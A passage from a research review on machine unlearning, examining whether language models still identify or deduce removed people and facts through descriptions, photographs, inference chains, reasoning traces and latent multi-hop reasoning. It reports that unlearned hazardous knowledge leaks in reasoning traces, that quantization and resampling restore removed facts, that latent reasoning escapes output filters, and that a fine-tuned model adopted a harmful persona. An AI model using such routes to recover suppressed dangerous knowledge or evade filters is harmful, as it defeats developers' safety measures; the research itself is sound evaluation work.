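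Mahmood and colleagues found that after training with a method called ReGLU, the model named the subject in only 1.5% of its answers in the main test. On a wider set of prompts, which also included questions in other languages and simulated conversations, they counted the subject as recovered 72% of the time. The model seems to have learned to avoid the name while still recognizing the person.

However, the 72% depends on a very permissive rule. A response counts as a recovery if it meets any of these conditions:

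- it contains the subject's name or a known alias
- it contains at least 15% of a list of keywords associated with the subject
- the model gives an average probability of at least 2% to words associated with the subject during the first eight steps of its answer.

By this rule, the original model recovered the subject 64% of the time, less often than the ReGLU model. Unlearning probably didn't teach the model anything about Taylor Swift, so the rule must also be measuring something other than recognition. It may be counting general talk about music, which could easily contain the right keywords. Some prompts invite such talk, including one that describes a South Asian singer of romantic Bollywood songs and asks which category of music fits the clue. The model can answer well by naming a genre, without recognizing Arijit Singh.

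The rate at which models produced the name or an alias is closer to what "recognition" usually means.

| Kind of prompt | Original model | ReGLU | ERUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickname or partial name | 57.8% | 37.0% | 7.9% |
| Description | 18.8% | 4.0% | 9.7% |
| Quiz clue | 37.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Placeholder for the name | 16.7% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

By this measure, ReGLU largely stopped the model from naming people whom the prompt only described. The exception was prompts containing a nickname such as "T. Swift", where the model may have just repeated the nickname. But the original model named the subject in fewer than one in five responses to descriptions, so these prompts were a weak test of recognition.

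ReGLU succeeded, but it also raised the model's perplexity on harmless text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, by 51%. There are also signs that the model kept the knowledge. In the first ten steps of an answer, the total probability of words associated with the subject was 13 times as high as in the original model, even though the name rarely appeared.

The other three existing methods hardly worked on names, so their results show little about the gap between names and descriptions. Their models still named the subject in 50% to 73% of answers in the main test. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that these methods were not designed to withstand such indirect prompts. ERUF had the lowest recovery rate for every kind of prompt, but its overall rate was still 20%.

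### Models that also see images

Many current models accept images as well as text, which gives a user more ways to identify someone without a name. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, built a test for this called IDUnlearn-Bench. They invented 60 people and gave each one 24 images, including faces, fingerprints and documents, as well as written details such as an address and a date of birth. They trained six models on direct questions about all 60 people, used seven methods to remove one or five of them, and then tested the models with 4,860 new questions in four families:

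- **Attribute access** gives a name, a face or a fingerprint and asks for a detail, such as the person's address.
- **Identity access** gives a detail, a record or an image and asks who the person is.
- **Identity binding** gives two pieces of evidence about one person, such as two photographs, and asks whether they belong together.
- **Identity reconstruction** combines several clues, for example to find out who is related to the person.

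Identity access is the closest to a reverse question. Sun and colleagues tested facts that the trained models could answer in both directions, from person to detail and from detail to person. They used a version of MMUnlearner, which changes only the parameters that matter most for the target, and restricted it to the language part of the model. After unlearning, three sizes of Qwen3-VL gave the detail for a person in 17%, 40% and 4% of cases, and the person for a detail in 67%, 100% and 60%.

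The imbalance doesn't hold for every model. With the same method, a seven-billion-parameter LLaVA model scored 42% on attribute access and only 12% on identity access. So a tester can't assume that the ability to name an entity from a description is always the one that remains after unlearning.

Sun and colleagues also tested models that had never seen the profiles, which gives a baseline for interpreting the overall scores. These models scored between 14% and 27% on identity access, probably in part because some of the documents show the person's name, and between 24% and 29% on reconstruction. The table shows the scores after removing five people. The brackets give the share of the improvement from training that remained, calculated by subtracting the baseline.

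| Model size and method | Attribute access | Identity access | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, GradDiff | 45% (35%) | 55% (69%) | 73% (91%) |
| 2 billion, MMUnlearner | 40% (30%) | 41% (33%) | 47% (38%) |
| 4 billion, MMUnlearner | 45% (39%) | 49% (57%) | 76% (110%) |
| 8 billion, MMUnlearner | 14% (7%) | 20% (11%) | 33% (11%) |

The models in the first and third rows lost more than half of what they had learned about the people's details but almost none of their ability to reconstruct an identity. In the second row, most of the apparent gap between the two disappears once the starting score is subtracted. The model in the last row retained little knowledge of any kind, so its reconstruction score of 33% mostly reflects guessing or reasoning that it could do anyway. But its score on the details of people it should have remembered also fell, from 100% to 64%.

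Guessing also affects the results for individual details. With 15 unlearned models taken together, Sun and colleagues could recover a person's gender in every case, their medication in 99% of cases, and their ID number in 31%. But 41 of the 60 people took no medication, so "none" was usually the right answer. Recovering a detail that many people share is therefore poor evidence that the model remembers a particular person.

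Sun and colleagues also report that reducing one kind of leak can increase another. In the smallest model, MMUnlearner cut attribute access from 99% to 40% but raised identity binding from 43% to 93%. These results suggest that the model became worse at giving a person's address and better at confirming that two photographs show the same person.

A simpler explanation is that the training made the model more inclined to say "yes" to everybody. Every pair in the binding test belongs together, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 100%. The binding score also rose from 34% to 74% for people the model was supposed to remember, which supports this explanation.

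The results for the eight-billion-parameter model are better evidence of a real trade-off. Its binding score rose from 65% to 78% for the forgotten people and fell from 52% to 30% for the others. But these results rest on questions about just five people. A test that mixed matching and non-matching pairs would settle whether the trade-off is real.

### Forgetting a name and recognizing a photograph

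A photograph, like a description, can identify a person without naming them. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures to test whether forgetting carries over from names to images. Its benchmark, UNLINK-VL, covers 250 real entities, including people, landmarks and films, that the models recognized both by name and by sight. Each fact is tested with two questions. For example, one asks where Taylor Swift was born, and the other shows a picture of her and asks where the person in it was born.

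They then trained models to forget using either named text or text paired with pictures, and tested each model both ways. The strongest of their four methods was NPO, applied to all the parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model. These are its results, as the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Training | Question with the name | Question with a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1 | 82.6 |
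| Text with the name | 49.8 | 71.0 |
| Text with a picture | 62.9 | 45.2 |

Training on names cut correct answers by 41% when the question used the name but by only 14% when it used a picture. In one example, the model said it didn't know exactly where Swift was born when asked about her by name, but answered "West Reading" when shown her picture. Training on pictures carried over better, cutting correct answers by 45% for questions with pictures and 26% for questions with names. Liu and colleagues found the same asymmetry with all four methods, both when they changed all the parameters and when they trained only a small add-on.

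After training on names, rewording the question but keeping the name raised accuracy by only about six points, to 55.6%, while replacing the name with a picture raised it by 21 points. The training's main weakness was therefore that it didn't cover other ways of identifying the person, which is also why descriptions can get around it.

Liu and colleagues don't establish why training on pictures carries over better. A model may have to recognize the person in a picture before it can retrieve the fact, so training on pictures would also affect some of the steps it uses to answer a question that gives the name. Training on names would leave the recognition step unchanged. Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment with written descriptions in place of pictures, although it would be easy with the same facts.

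Forgetting was partial even in the best case. The models still answered nearly half of the questions in the form they had been trained on. After training on names, accuracy on questions that needed a second fact, reached through the first, fell only from 70% to 53%. Accuracy on related entities that the models should have remembered fell from 82% to 67%.

### Bigger models and less famous people

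The largest model in any of these studies has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models probably have. The little evidence on size doesn't suggest that larger models avoid the problem. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, training only a small add-on, and found slightly less forgetting than at eight billion and the same asymmetry between names and pictures. Sun and colleagues found no consistent effect of size. The largest Qwen3-VL model forgot the most, but a LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters answered more identity questions after unlearning than one with seven billion.

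The number of people to forget may matter more. When Sun and colleagues made a model forget five people instead of one, more knowledge remained in 16 of 20 comparisons. Tests on a single person could therefore make a method look better than it would be for a company that receives many requests.

The choice of entities is a more serious limit when applying these results to someone like Mara Teld. The *Challenger* disaster and Taylor Swift appear in a vast number of texts, in many different word orders, so a model can get from a description to the name in many ways. Liu and colleagues deliberately excluded entities that the models didn't already recognize. The invented people of Sun and colleagues are obscure, but the models had just been trained on 10,050 questions about them, whereas a model might learn about a botanist from only a few web pages. None of these studies tested unlearning on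 real people whom the model barely knows.

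## Can the model deduce what was removed from facts it still holds?

A model can often deduce a removed fact from those it still holds, and so can a person who questions it. Even if a developer erases every stored link between Mara Teld and her moss, anyone who learns from the model that the moss honors Ilse Teld and that Ilse's sister is Mara can connect Mara to the moss. Deep unlearning aims to prevent this by removing a fact along with enough others that nobody can deduce it from what remains.

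### Facts, rules and what follows from them

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, gave this goal a formal definition. They write a fact as a triple, so (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross) means that Camila's husband is Xavier. Rules state which facts together imply another fact. One of their rules is

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y).

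In words, if a woman's husband is somebody's father, that person is her child. The deductive closure of a set of facts K under a set of rules R, written Ω(K, R), contains K and everything that can be derived from it using R, in any number of steps. An unlearning method that removes the facts U has deeply unlearned a target fact k if k is not in Ω(K \ U, R).

Deleting everything would meet this condition, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal deletion, in which no smaller part of U would have been enough. In their example of an invented family, the model holds the facts that Camila's child is Wyatt Ross, that Wyatt's father is Xavier, and that Camila's husband is Xavier. The target is the first fact.

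| Facts deleted | Does the target still follow? |
|---|---|
| Camila's child | Yes, from her marriage and Wyatt's father |
| Camila's child and Wyatt's father | No |
| Camila's child and Camila's husband | No |
| All three | No, but one deletion was unnecessary |

The definition treats deleting Wyatt's father and deleting Camila's marriage as equally good.

The more facts a model holds about the family, the more ways there are to deduce the target fact. If it also holds the fact that Wyatt's mother is Camila, that fact must be removed too, because it implies the target by itself. A deleted fact can also be deduced again from one that remains. If the model still holds the fact that Xavier's child is Wyatt, it's easy to work out who Wyatt's father is.

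Wu and colleagues therefore search backwards from the target fact. For every combination of facts that implies it, they pick one fact at random to delete, then treat that fact as a new target. Afterwards they restore any fact that didn't need to be deleted. Different random choices lead to different minimal sets of deletions, and for more than half of the facts in their dataset, the search found between 6 and 17 such sets. Removing a single fact could take more than ten deletions.

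### What deep unlearning costs

Strictly speaking, deep unlearning either succeeds or fails, since the target either follows from the remaining facts or doesn't. Wu and colleagues also use two graded measures. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method deleted, using whichever minimal set gives the highest figure:

Recall = max over minimal sets U* of |U ∩ U*| / |U*|.

Accuracy is the share of all facts outside that minimal set that the model still knows:

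Accuracy = |(K \ U*) \ U| / |K \ U*|.

A method can have high recall and still leave the target deducible. A method that deletes only the fact about Camila's child covers one of the two facts in each minimal set, so its recall is 50%, but the target can still be deduced. If a minimal set has ten facts and a method deletes nine of them and nothing else, its recall is 90%, but the target is still deducible by the definition of a minimal set.

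Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, connected by 48 rules. They called the dataset EDU-RELAT, and later work calls it Eval-DU. They trained four models on it, then used four methods to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. The first two methods were gradient ascent and NPO. The third, the task vector method, trains a copy of the model further on the target and then shifts the original model's parameters in the opposite direction. The fourth was the method Eldan and Russinovich had used on Harry Potter. The table shows the two largest models' accuracy once recall had reached at least 80%.

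| Method | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 77% | 72% |
| NPO | 69% | 74% |
| Task vector | 64% | 63% |
| Harry Potter method | 7% | 19% |

Even in the best result, 77%, the model lost about 160 other facts to forget one. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, so most of the loss came from the extra deletions. The damage was mainly to family relationships. With gradient ascent, both Llama models kept only about 60% of these, compared with more than 80% of the biographical facts. The two smaller models generally did worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts depend on each other, but they didn't test this.

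The experiment's questions give both names and ask for the relationship, as in "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?" The experiment therefore measures which facts the model still holds and what a questioner could deduce from them, but it does not show that the model would make the deduction without help.

### When the remaining facts only point to the answer

The rule about husbands and fathers isn't always true, since Camila could be Wyatt's stepmother. Many everyday inferences also make a conclusion likely without proving it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu et al., 2025) replaces the fixed rules with a graph of related facts and uses OpenAI's o4-mini to rate how strongly the graph supports the target.

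To build the graph, they asked the unlearned model whether each candidate fact was true, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the options. They measured the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when it is split evenly between two. They added a fact to the graph if the model chose "Yes" and H was at most 1. They followed these facts outwards from the subject of the target for up to three steps, taking the candidates from YAGO3-10, a public collection of over a million facts.

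The judge, instructed to use only the graph, then scored it from 0 (the target can't be inferred) to 5 (almost certain). Its scores correlated strongly with those of PhD students on 50 targets.

The effectiveness of an unlearning method is the average relative fall in this score, so 1 means the remaining facts no longer support the target and 0 means no change. Wei and colleagues calculated it once from the target fact alone and once from the whole graph. They tested five methods on two models with seven to eight billion parameters, in 40 combinations of method, model and training format. In all 40, effectiveness was lower when calculated from the whole graph.

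They report the differences as percentages, and the fall exceeded 30% in more than half of the combinations. Many of these percentages make the fall look larger than it is, because the method had hardly removed the target. For example, one fall of 74% was from 0.027 to 0.007. The median absolute difference was about 0.08. The table shows four of the combinations.

| Method and model | Effectiveness, target alone | Effectiveness, with related facts | Nearby facts with unchanged answers |
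|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB, Llama | 0.211 | 0.033 | 99.7% |
| NPO, Qwen | 0.389 | 0.244 | 94.3% |
| NPO, Llama | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| NegGrad+, Llama | 0.956 | 0.904 | 17.5% |

SCRUB trains the model to imitate the original model except on the target, and NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on other facts. NegGrad+ blocked nearly all inference of the target but also changed the model's answers about most nearby facts. Wei and colleagues observe that a method that preserves nearby knowledge usually also preserves the facts that support the target.

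Wei and colleagues targeted, among other facts, that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model's uncertainty about this fact rose from 0.252 to 1.127, which would normally count as forgetting. But the model retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred the target from those two facts. The inference is a good guess rather than a deduction, since a property company can own buildings by many architects. Whether it counts as a leak depends on how much harm a good guess can do. Even facts the model held with little confidence contributed to such guesses, and when Wei and colleagues admitted only facts held with more confidence, the unlearning methods appeared more effective.

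### Questions that depend on a removed fact

A tester can also ask a question that the model should no longer be able to answer. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) does this with MQuAKE, a collection of questions that each join two to four facts from Wikidata. If a model has forgotten that Elon Musk runs Tesla, it should fail on "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?", even if it still knows where Musk was born. This question is two-hop because it joins two facts through Musk, and indirect because it identifies him only by his job.

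Facts were removed using NPO combined with further training on facts to keep. The table shows how often the model ranked the correct answer first.

| Questions | Llama, 8 billion: before | After | Phi-3.5 Mini: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a removed fact | 99.2% | 66.8% | 89.1% | 36.6% |
| Joining a removed fact to others | 98.1% | 90.0% | 81.4% | 88.5% |

The Phi model became worse at recalling the removed facts but better at answering questions that depend on them. The extra training probably explains the improvement, because the model also improved on joined questions that rely only on facts it was supposed to keep.

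A user would see the model's written answers rather than this ranking. Llama's answers to the joined questions contained only 29% of the correct wording, both before and after unlearning. Phi's figure dropped from 53% to 27%, but it dropped almost as far, from 54% to 32%, on joined questions that the model should still have answered. The experiment shows that the right answer remained easy to extract, but not that the model would give it to anyone who asked. Nor does it show that the model joined two facts. When a model answers without written reasoning, it may be using a connection it learned directly, such as from text that mentions both Tesla's CEO and Pretoria.

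### Six patterns of inference

A chain of facts is only one way to reach a removed fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests six patterns of inference, using questions based on MQuAKE and the Harry Potter books. It reports forget quality, the share of the model's original accuracy that it lost after unlearning, so a score of 100% means that the model lost every answer it had. The table illustrates the patterns with Teld's post at the Orvel garden and gives the scores of two methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

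| Pattern | Illustration | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct question) | Which garden does Mara Teld direct? | 72% | 22% |
| Chain of facts | In which valley is the garden that Mara Teld directs? | 61% | 33% |
| General rule applied to a case | Garden directors must live on site. Where must Mara Teld live? | 63% | 7% |
| Substitution of an equivalent | Which garden does the botanist who named a moss after her sister direct? | 60% | 82% |
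| Shared property | Which garden have both Mara Teld and her predecessor directed? | 44% | 88% |
| Elimination | Of the valley's three gardens, Mara Teld runs neither Linden nor Quay. Which does she run? | 31% | 81% |
| Reasoning back from a failed condition | Garden directors must live on site. If Mara Teld moved away, which garden would need a new director? | 27% | 11% |

With NPO, the model forgot less under every pattern than when asked directly, but with RMU it forgot far more under substitution, shared properties and elimination.

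Substitution matters most for recognition. It relies on Leibniz's law, the principle that if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. Qian and colleagues tested six methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 11 of the 18 combinations, forgetting was weaker after substitution than on direct questions. With the task vector method, it was weaker on all three models, with scores falling from 59% to 40%, from 61% to 39% and from 69% to 58%. Replacing the name therefore weakens forgetting with some methods, but not reliably. The benchmark's substitutes are aliases of the subject, which are easier to match to a name than a set of clues is.

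A low score doesn't always mean that the removed fact survived. In the elimination question about Teld, a model that knows only the names of the valley's gardens can find the answer. Qian and colleagues compare each model with its own earlier accuracy rather than with a model that never learned the fact, so they can't tell whether a model kept the fact or found the answer without it. Some of their scores are negative. After one unlearning method, a model's accuracy on questions that apply a general rule rose by 55%. Unlearning can hardly have taught the model the missing facts, so it probably changed how the model handles that style of question.

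A high forget quality can also mislead, because a model that reasons badly will fail questions that need several steps, whatever facts it holds. On the MQuAKE questions, the method PALU had a forget quality of 93% with the Llama model, but it also halved the model's score on a general reasoning test.

The removed facts were also easy to restore. Rounding the NPO model's parameters to a lower precision, a common way to save memory, brought back about 82% of the lost answers for both direct and multi-step questions. Asking repeatedly with some randomness in the output brought back 49% of the lost answers for direct questions and 59% for multi-step ones.

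### What remains in the reasoning

Reasoning models write intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, before they answer. In the trace, a model can list related facts and combine them, which the questioner would otherwise have to do. The trace can also reveal something that the final answer leaves out.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, used RMU on reasoning models to remove hazardous knowledge, which they tested with multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called WMDP. Judged by the final answers, the unlearning worked. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini sort the traces of an eight-billion-parameter model into four categories:

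- the trace is irrelevant to the question
- it adds knowledge that bears on the question or its answer
- it correctly rules out at least one wrong option
- it points to the correct answer, openly or by implication.

Wang and colleagues count the last three categories as leaks, and 19.7% of traces fell into one of them. This count may be too strict, because a model can sometimes rule out an option with ordinary school biology. They also report no comparable figure for a model that never learned the hazardous material. They tried to stop the leaks by making the model skip its reasoning, or by discouraging words such as "wait" that often introduce second thoughts, but neither method worked reliably.

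In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) describe a model that was supposed to forget an invented author, Kalkidan Abera. When they asked what had inspired Abera to write about health, the model wrote in its trace that she is Ethiopian and named one of her books, so it had plainly recognized her. Its final answer also discussed her inspiration, but they cite earlier work in which a model's answer was evasive and its trace still revealed the facts.

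Training the model on its reasoning traces can cause a different failure. Wang and colleagues developed a method that disrupts the model's internal activity during the reasoning steps to be forgotten. When Maccoby and Wang tested it on invented authors, the model's reasoning collapsed on 95–100% of the prompts about forgotten people. In their example, the model repeated fragments of text and never reached an answer. A model in that state reveals nothing about these people, but a user could infer from the breakdown which people it was supposed to forget.

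Maccoby and Wang's own system monitors the trace as the model writes it. When a sentence leaks, the system cuts the trace there and steers the model towards an "I don't know" answer. They report no leaks in the final answers and almost none in the traces. The system only suppresses the facts and never changes the parameters, so anyone who can run the model without it gets the facts back.

Neither study separates traces in which the model recalled the removed fact from those in which it deduced it. The difference matters because removing the fact more thoroughly would address recall, but preventing deduction requires removing something else, such as the facts the model reasons from.

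### Whose facts have to go?

The main objection to deep unlearning is that the additional facts it deletes usually involve other people. To hide that Wyatt is Camila's child, a developer must also delete either the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father or the fact that Xavier is married to Camila. Some supporting facts aren't about anyone in particular. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano can deduce it from the crater at the summit and the fact that volcanic activity forms craters. To block that deduction, a developer must delete either the fact about Mount Fuji's crater or the general fact about how craters form.

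Part of the damage in these experiments comes from crude methods, and better ones could reduce it. Wu and colleagues' models lost about 160 facts, when a perfect method might have needed to delete only ten or so. No improvement in technique can avoid that smaller loss, because deep unlearning itself requires it.

The usual measures can also omit this loss. In the table from Wei and colleagues, NPO on the Llama model seems close to ideal, with an effectiveness of 0.585 and 93.6% of nearby answers unchanged. But the nearby facts exclude those that support the target, and only about 6% of those supporting facts remained. Wu and colleagues' accuracy also excludes the minimal set, so neither figure counts the facts about other people that are lost when the method works as intended.

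Deep unlearning also requires more than retraining would achieve, since a retrained model would still learn about Camila's marriage and who Wyatt's father is, and could connect the two facts. Choi and colleagues expect models to fail questions that depend on a removed fact, but concede that it is debatable how many steps the forgetting should extend. They note that facts are so interconnected that following the links could in theory remove much broader knowledge.

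*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) goes further and treats a successful deduction as an achievement. It proposes removing a scientific result from a model, along with its paraphrases, the lemmas behind it and other facts that entail it, then testing whether the model can derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools. Success would be evidence that the model can produce new knowledge rather than only recall it. The test requires distinguishing facts that reveal the result from principles that anyone may reason from. A developer who wants to block deductions about a person needs to make a similar distinction.

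The objection rules out blocking every deduction, but it is weaker against blocking some of them. When there are several minimal sets, a developer can delete the one that affects other people least. If Camila made the request, deleting the fact of her marriage is fairer than deleting the fact of who Wyatt's father is, because the marriage is at least partly hers to withdraw. Wu and colleagues' measures don't account for this preference because they count every fact equally, but a developer could add weights.

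Teld's case is harder because, to hide her link to the moss, a developer would have to remove either the moss or a sister from what the model knows about Ilse, who never asked it to forget anything.

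## Can a model combine scattered clues without writing out its reasoning?

A model can often combine scattered clues without writing out its reasoning, though not reliably. This matters because developers then have no reasoning trace to search for a forgotten name.

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when the steps appear neither in the prompt nor in the model's own text. It comes in two forms that bear on recognition:

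- **Inductive out-of-context reasoning** draws on many training texts to infer something that none of them states. A model that had read hundreds of separate remarks about an unnamed garden director might work out who she is.
- **Two-hop reasoning without written steps** joins two stored facts inside a single answer. Evans's example asks which writer received the literature Nobel in Taylor Swift's birth year. A model that immediately replies "Camilo José Cela" has presumably found the year 1989 internally and then the winner for that year.

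Evans concedes that nobody can be sure a model hasn't memorized such an answer. Researchers therefore pick combinations that are unlikely to appear together in any text.

### Five unnamed cities

Removing every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data may not stop a model from learning it if other texts still hint at it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots*, using a city's identity as a harmless substitute for the dangerous fact. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short statements about how far each coded city is from known cities, and in which direction. In one statement, City 50337 was about 11,800 kilometers from Santiago.

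No single statement was enough to identify a city, because all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers from it. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 kilometers to each distance, so that the model couldn't match the distance to one it had memorized. They trained ten models, each with different code names and wordings.

When asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time. The baseline is how often they gave that name when asked about any of the five codes. For each code, the probabilities of the five names add up to at most 100%, so the baseline averages at most 20%. A model that had learned only that the answers were five famous cities would have scored far below 56%.

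The models could also use what they had inferred. One set of questions asked for a common food in the coded city and offered five dishes, four of them from other countries in the same region. The models had to infer the country first, and they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%.

The models seem to have worked out the locations during training rather than when asked. An ordinary GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and allowed no written reasoning. When both were fine-tuned on this kind of data, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the questions about the cities.

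These results are better than they would be with less famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Treutlein and colleagues chose famous cities for this reason.

The models also had help that ordinary text wouldn't give them. Every statement about a given city used the same code, and a standing instruction told the model that each code stood for a real city. In a harder task without such labels, the researchers trained models on groups of three inputs and outputs, each produced by one of two arithmetic rules, without naming the rules or saying that there were two. The models later picked the two correct rules from five candidates more often than the baseline, but still did poorly.

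Another of their tasks shows how weak each clue can be. They trained models on the results of single coin flips, with some coins biased. Telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. When asked outright, every model favored 80%, whichever of the two coins it was trained on. But the models trained on the 80% coin favored that answer more strongly, and this difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. A model can therefore gather information from many texts even when its answers don't show it.

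### From ninety clues to a person

In 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed that scattered clues can also lead a model to a person. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 biographical attributes that matched Adolf Hitler. Each was harmless on its own and also fitted other people. After training, the model adopted Hitler's persona and behaved badly in ways the attributes did not involve.

They explain results of this kind with Bayes' rule:

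P(persona | training answers) ∝ P(training answers | persona) × P(persona).

The first factor is large because the answers are far more probable coming from the person they fit than from an ordinary assistant. The second factor is large for a person or type of speaker who appears often in the model's earlier training text. Betley and colleagues offer this explanation after the fact and don't present it as a way to predict the effect of a given dataset.

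The same reasoning would explain why GPT-3.5 preferred Istanbul to Ankara, since Istanbul appears in far more text. It also suggests that Mara Teld is safer from this kind of inference than a celebrity. Ninety true remarks about her would fit her just as well, but a model with little information about her would be unlikely to identify her from them.

The effect also depends on the model. In a related experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to answer with bird names that went out of use after the 19th century. When asked about other things, GPT-4.1 acted as if it were living in that century. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the effect was much weaker in an open-weight model and not significant in Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. A small model's failure to connect the clues is therefore weak evidence of what a larger one would do.

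Together, the clues led the model to adopt a particular person's persona. But adopting a persona is also different from answering "Who is this?", so the experiment doesn't show how reliably the model would name him from a description.

### Clues in the prompt and a name from training

When a user describes someone and asks for the name, the clues are in the prompt, but the model must find the name in what it learned. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested something close to this in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. Abduction means inferring the best explanation for an observation.

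Researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. The researchers then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier answers followed one of the habits, and asked the model its name.

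GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German answers, but it already did so 49% of the time with no examples. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and examples of Axolotl's habit made it less likely to give that name. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

The difference may be because German is much easier to notice than a preference for vowels, but Imran and colleagues leave the cause open. They also can't say how GPT-4o found the name. It may have inferred the description from the German answers and then the name from the description, or training may have made the name and the description so similar internally that one evoked the other.

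These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what current models can do. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini.

### Joining two remembered facts

Answering the indirect question "Which garden does the botanist who named an alpine moss after her sister direct?" can require two hops, from the moss to Mara Teld and from her to the Orvel garden. The model doesn't have to write her name, so a filter that searches its output for "Mara Teld" would not catch the answer.

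Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, measured how well open models combine facts with reasoning switched off. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They discarded chains with shortcuts, such as a direct link between the first and last entities. They tested each model only on chains where it could answer a separate question about every fact.

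For comparison, they put the facts of each chain into the prompt. They gave the entities invented names, so that memory couldn't help, and mixed in 16 other chains as decoys. These are the results for three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron:

| Facts to join | Remembered from training | Given in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 37–64% | 100% |
| Three | – | At least 94% |
| Six | 2–6% | 4–29% |

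The models therefore failed on between a third and two thirds of the two-fact questions even though they knew both facts. Almost all of these were failures to combine the facts, since the same models made no mistakes when both facts were in the prompt.

When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so that the models could also use their memory, accuracy on six-fact chains rose to 36–71%. The models could handle much longer chains with memory and prompt together than with either alone. A user who pastes true background facts into a prompt may therefore get a correct answer that the model could not have produced from memory.

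Having the facts in the prompt doesn't always help. In a separate test, Detkov and colleagues gave the models a list of links among 50 to 60 arbitrary labels. The three models could name a direct neighbor of a given label 99–100% of the time, but they could name a label exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time.

Small models can fail even when the facts are in the prompt and the question is very simple. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to eight billion parameters from scratch. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. For example, it might say that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. When asked for Bob's birth year, the best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years. Most of that advantage disappeared when the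 prompt also contained 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated text. These models had not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant, so assistants of the same size may do better.

How a model learned the facts matters too. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to join two invented facts, but could join an invented fact to one they had learned in their original training.

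### Why two known facts may not combine

The likely reason is that a fact may be stored in a part of the network that the computation has already passed. In a standard language model, no layer runs twice for the same word. To answer a two-hop question about entity A without writing anything down, it has to compute

answer = f₂(f₁(A, r₁), r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two relations. The lower layers do the first lookup, f₁, which finds the linking entity. The upper layers do the second, f₂, which starts from that entity. The second fact therefore helps only if the upper layers can look it up.

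In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this in a small eight-layer model trained on 40,000 invented facts. They also trained it on two-hop questions, but 5% of the facts appeared only on their own and never in those questions. The model learned all the facts and could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long they trained the model.

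The linking entity became readable inside the model by the fifth layer, so the first lookup had worked. But when the model answered a question about a single fact, the lower layers had found the answer by that point, and the upper layers only converted it into output. Training had therefore never taught the upper layers to look up that fact. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, the model did substantially better on the questions it had been failing.

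Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring how much very small models could store. With N people and R relations between them, the facts take up roughly

- N × R × log₂ N bits if the model stores each fact once
- twice as much if it stores each fact once for each lookup
- R times as much if it memorizes the answer to every two-hop question separately.

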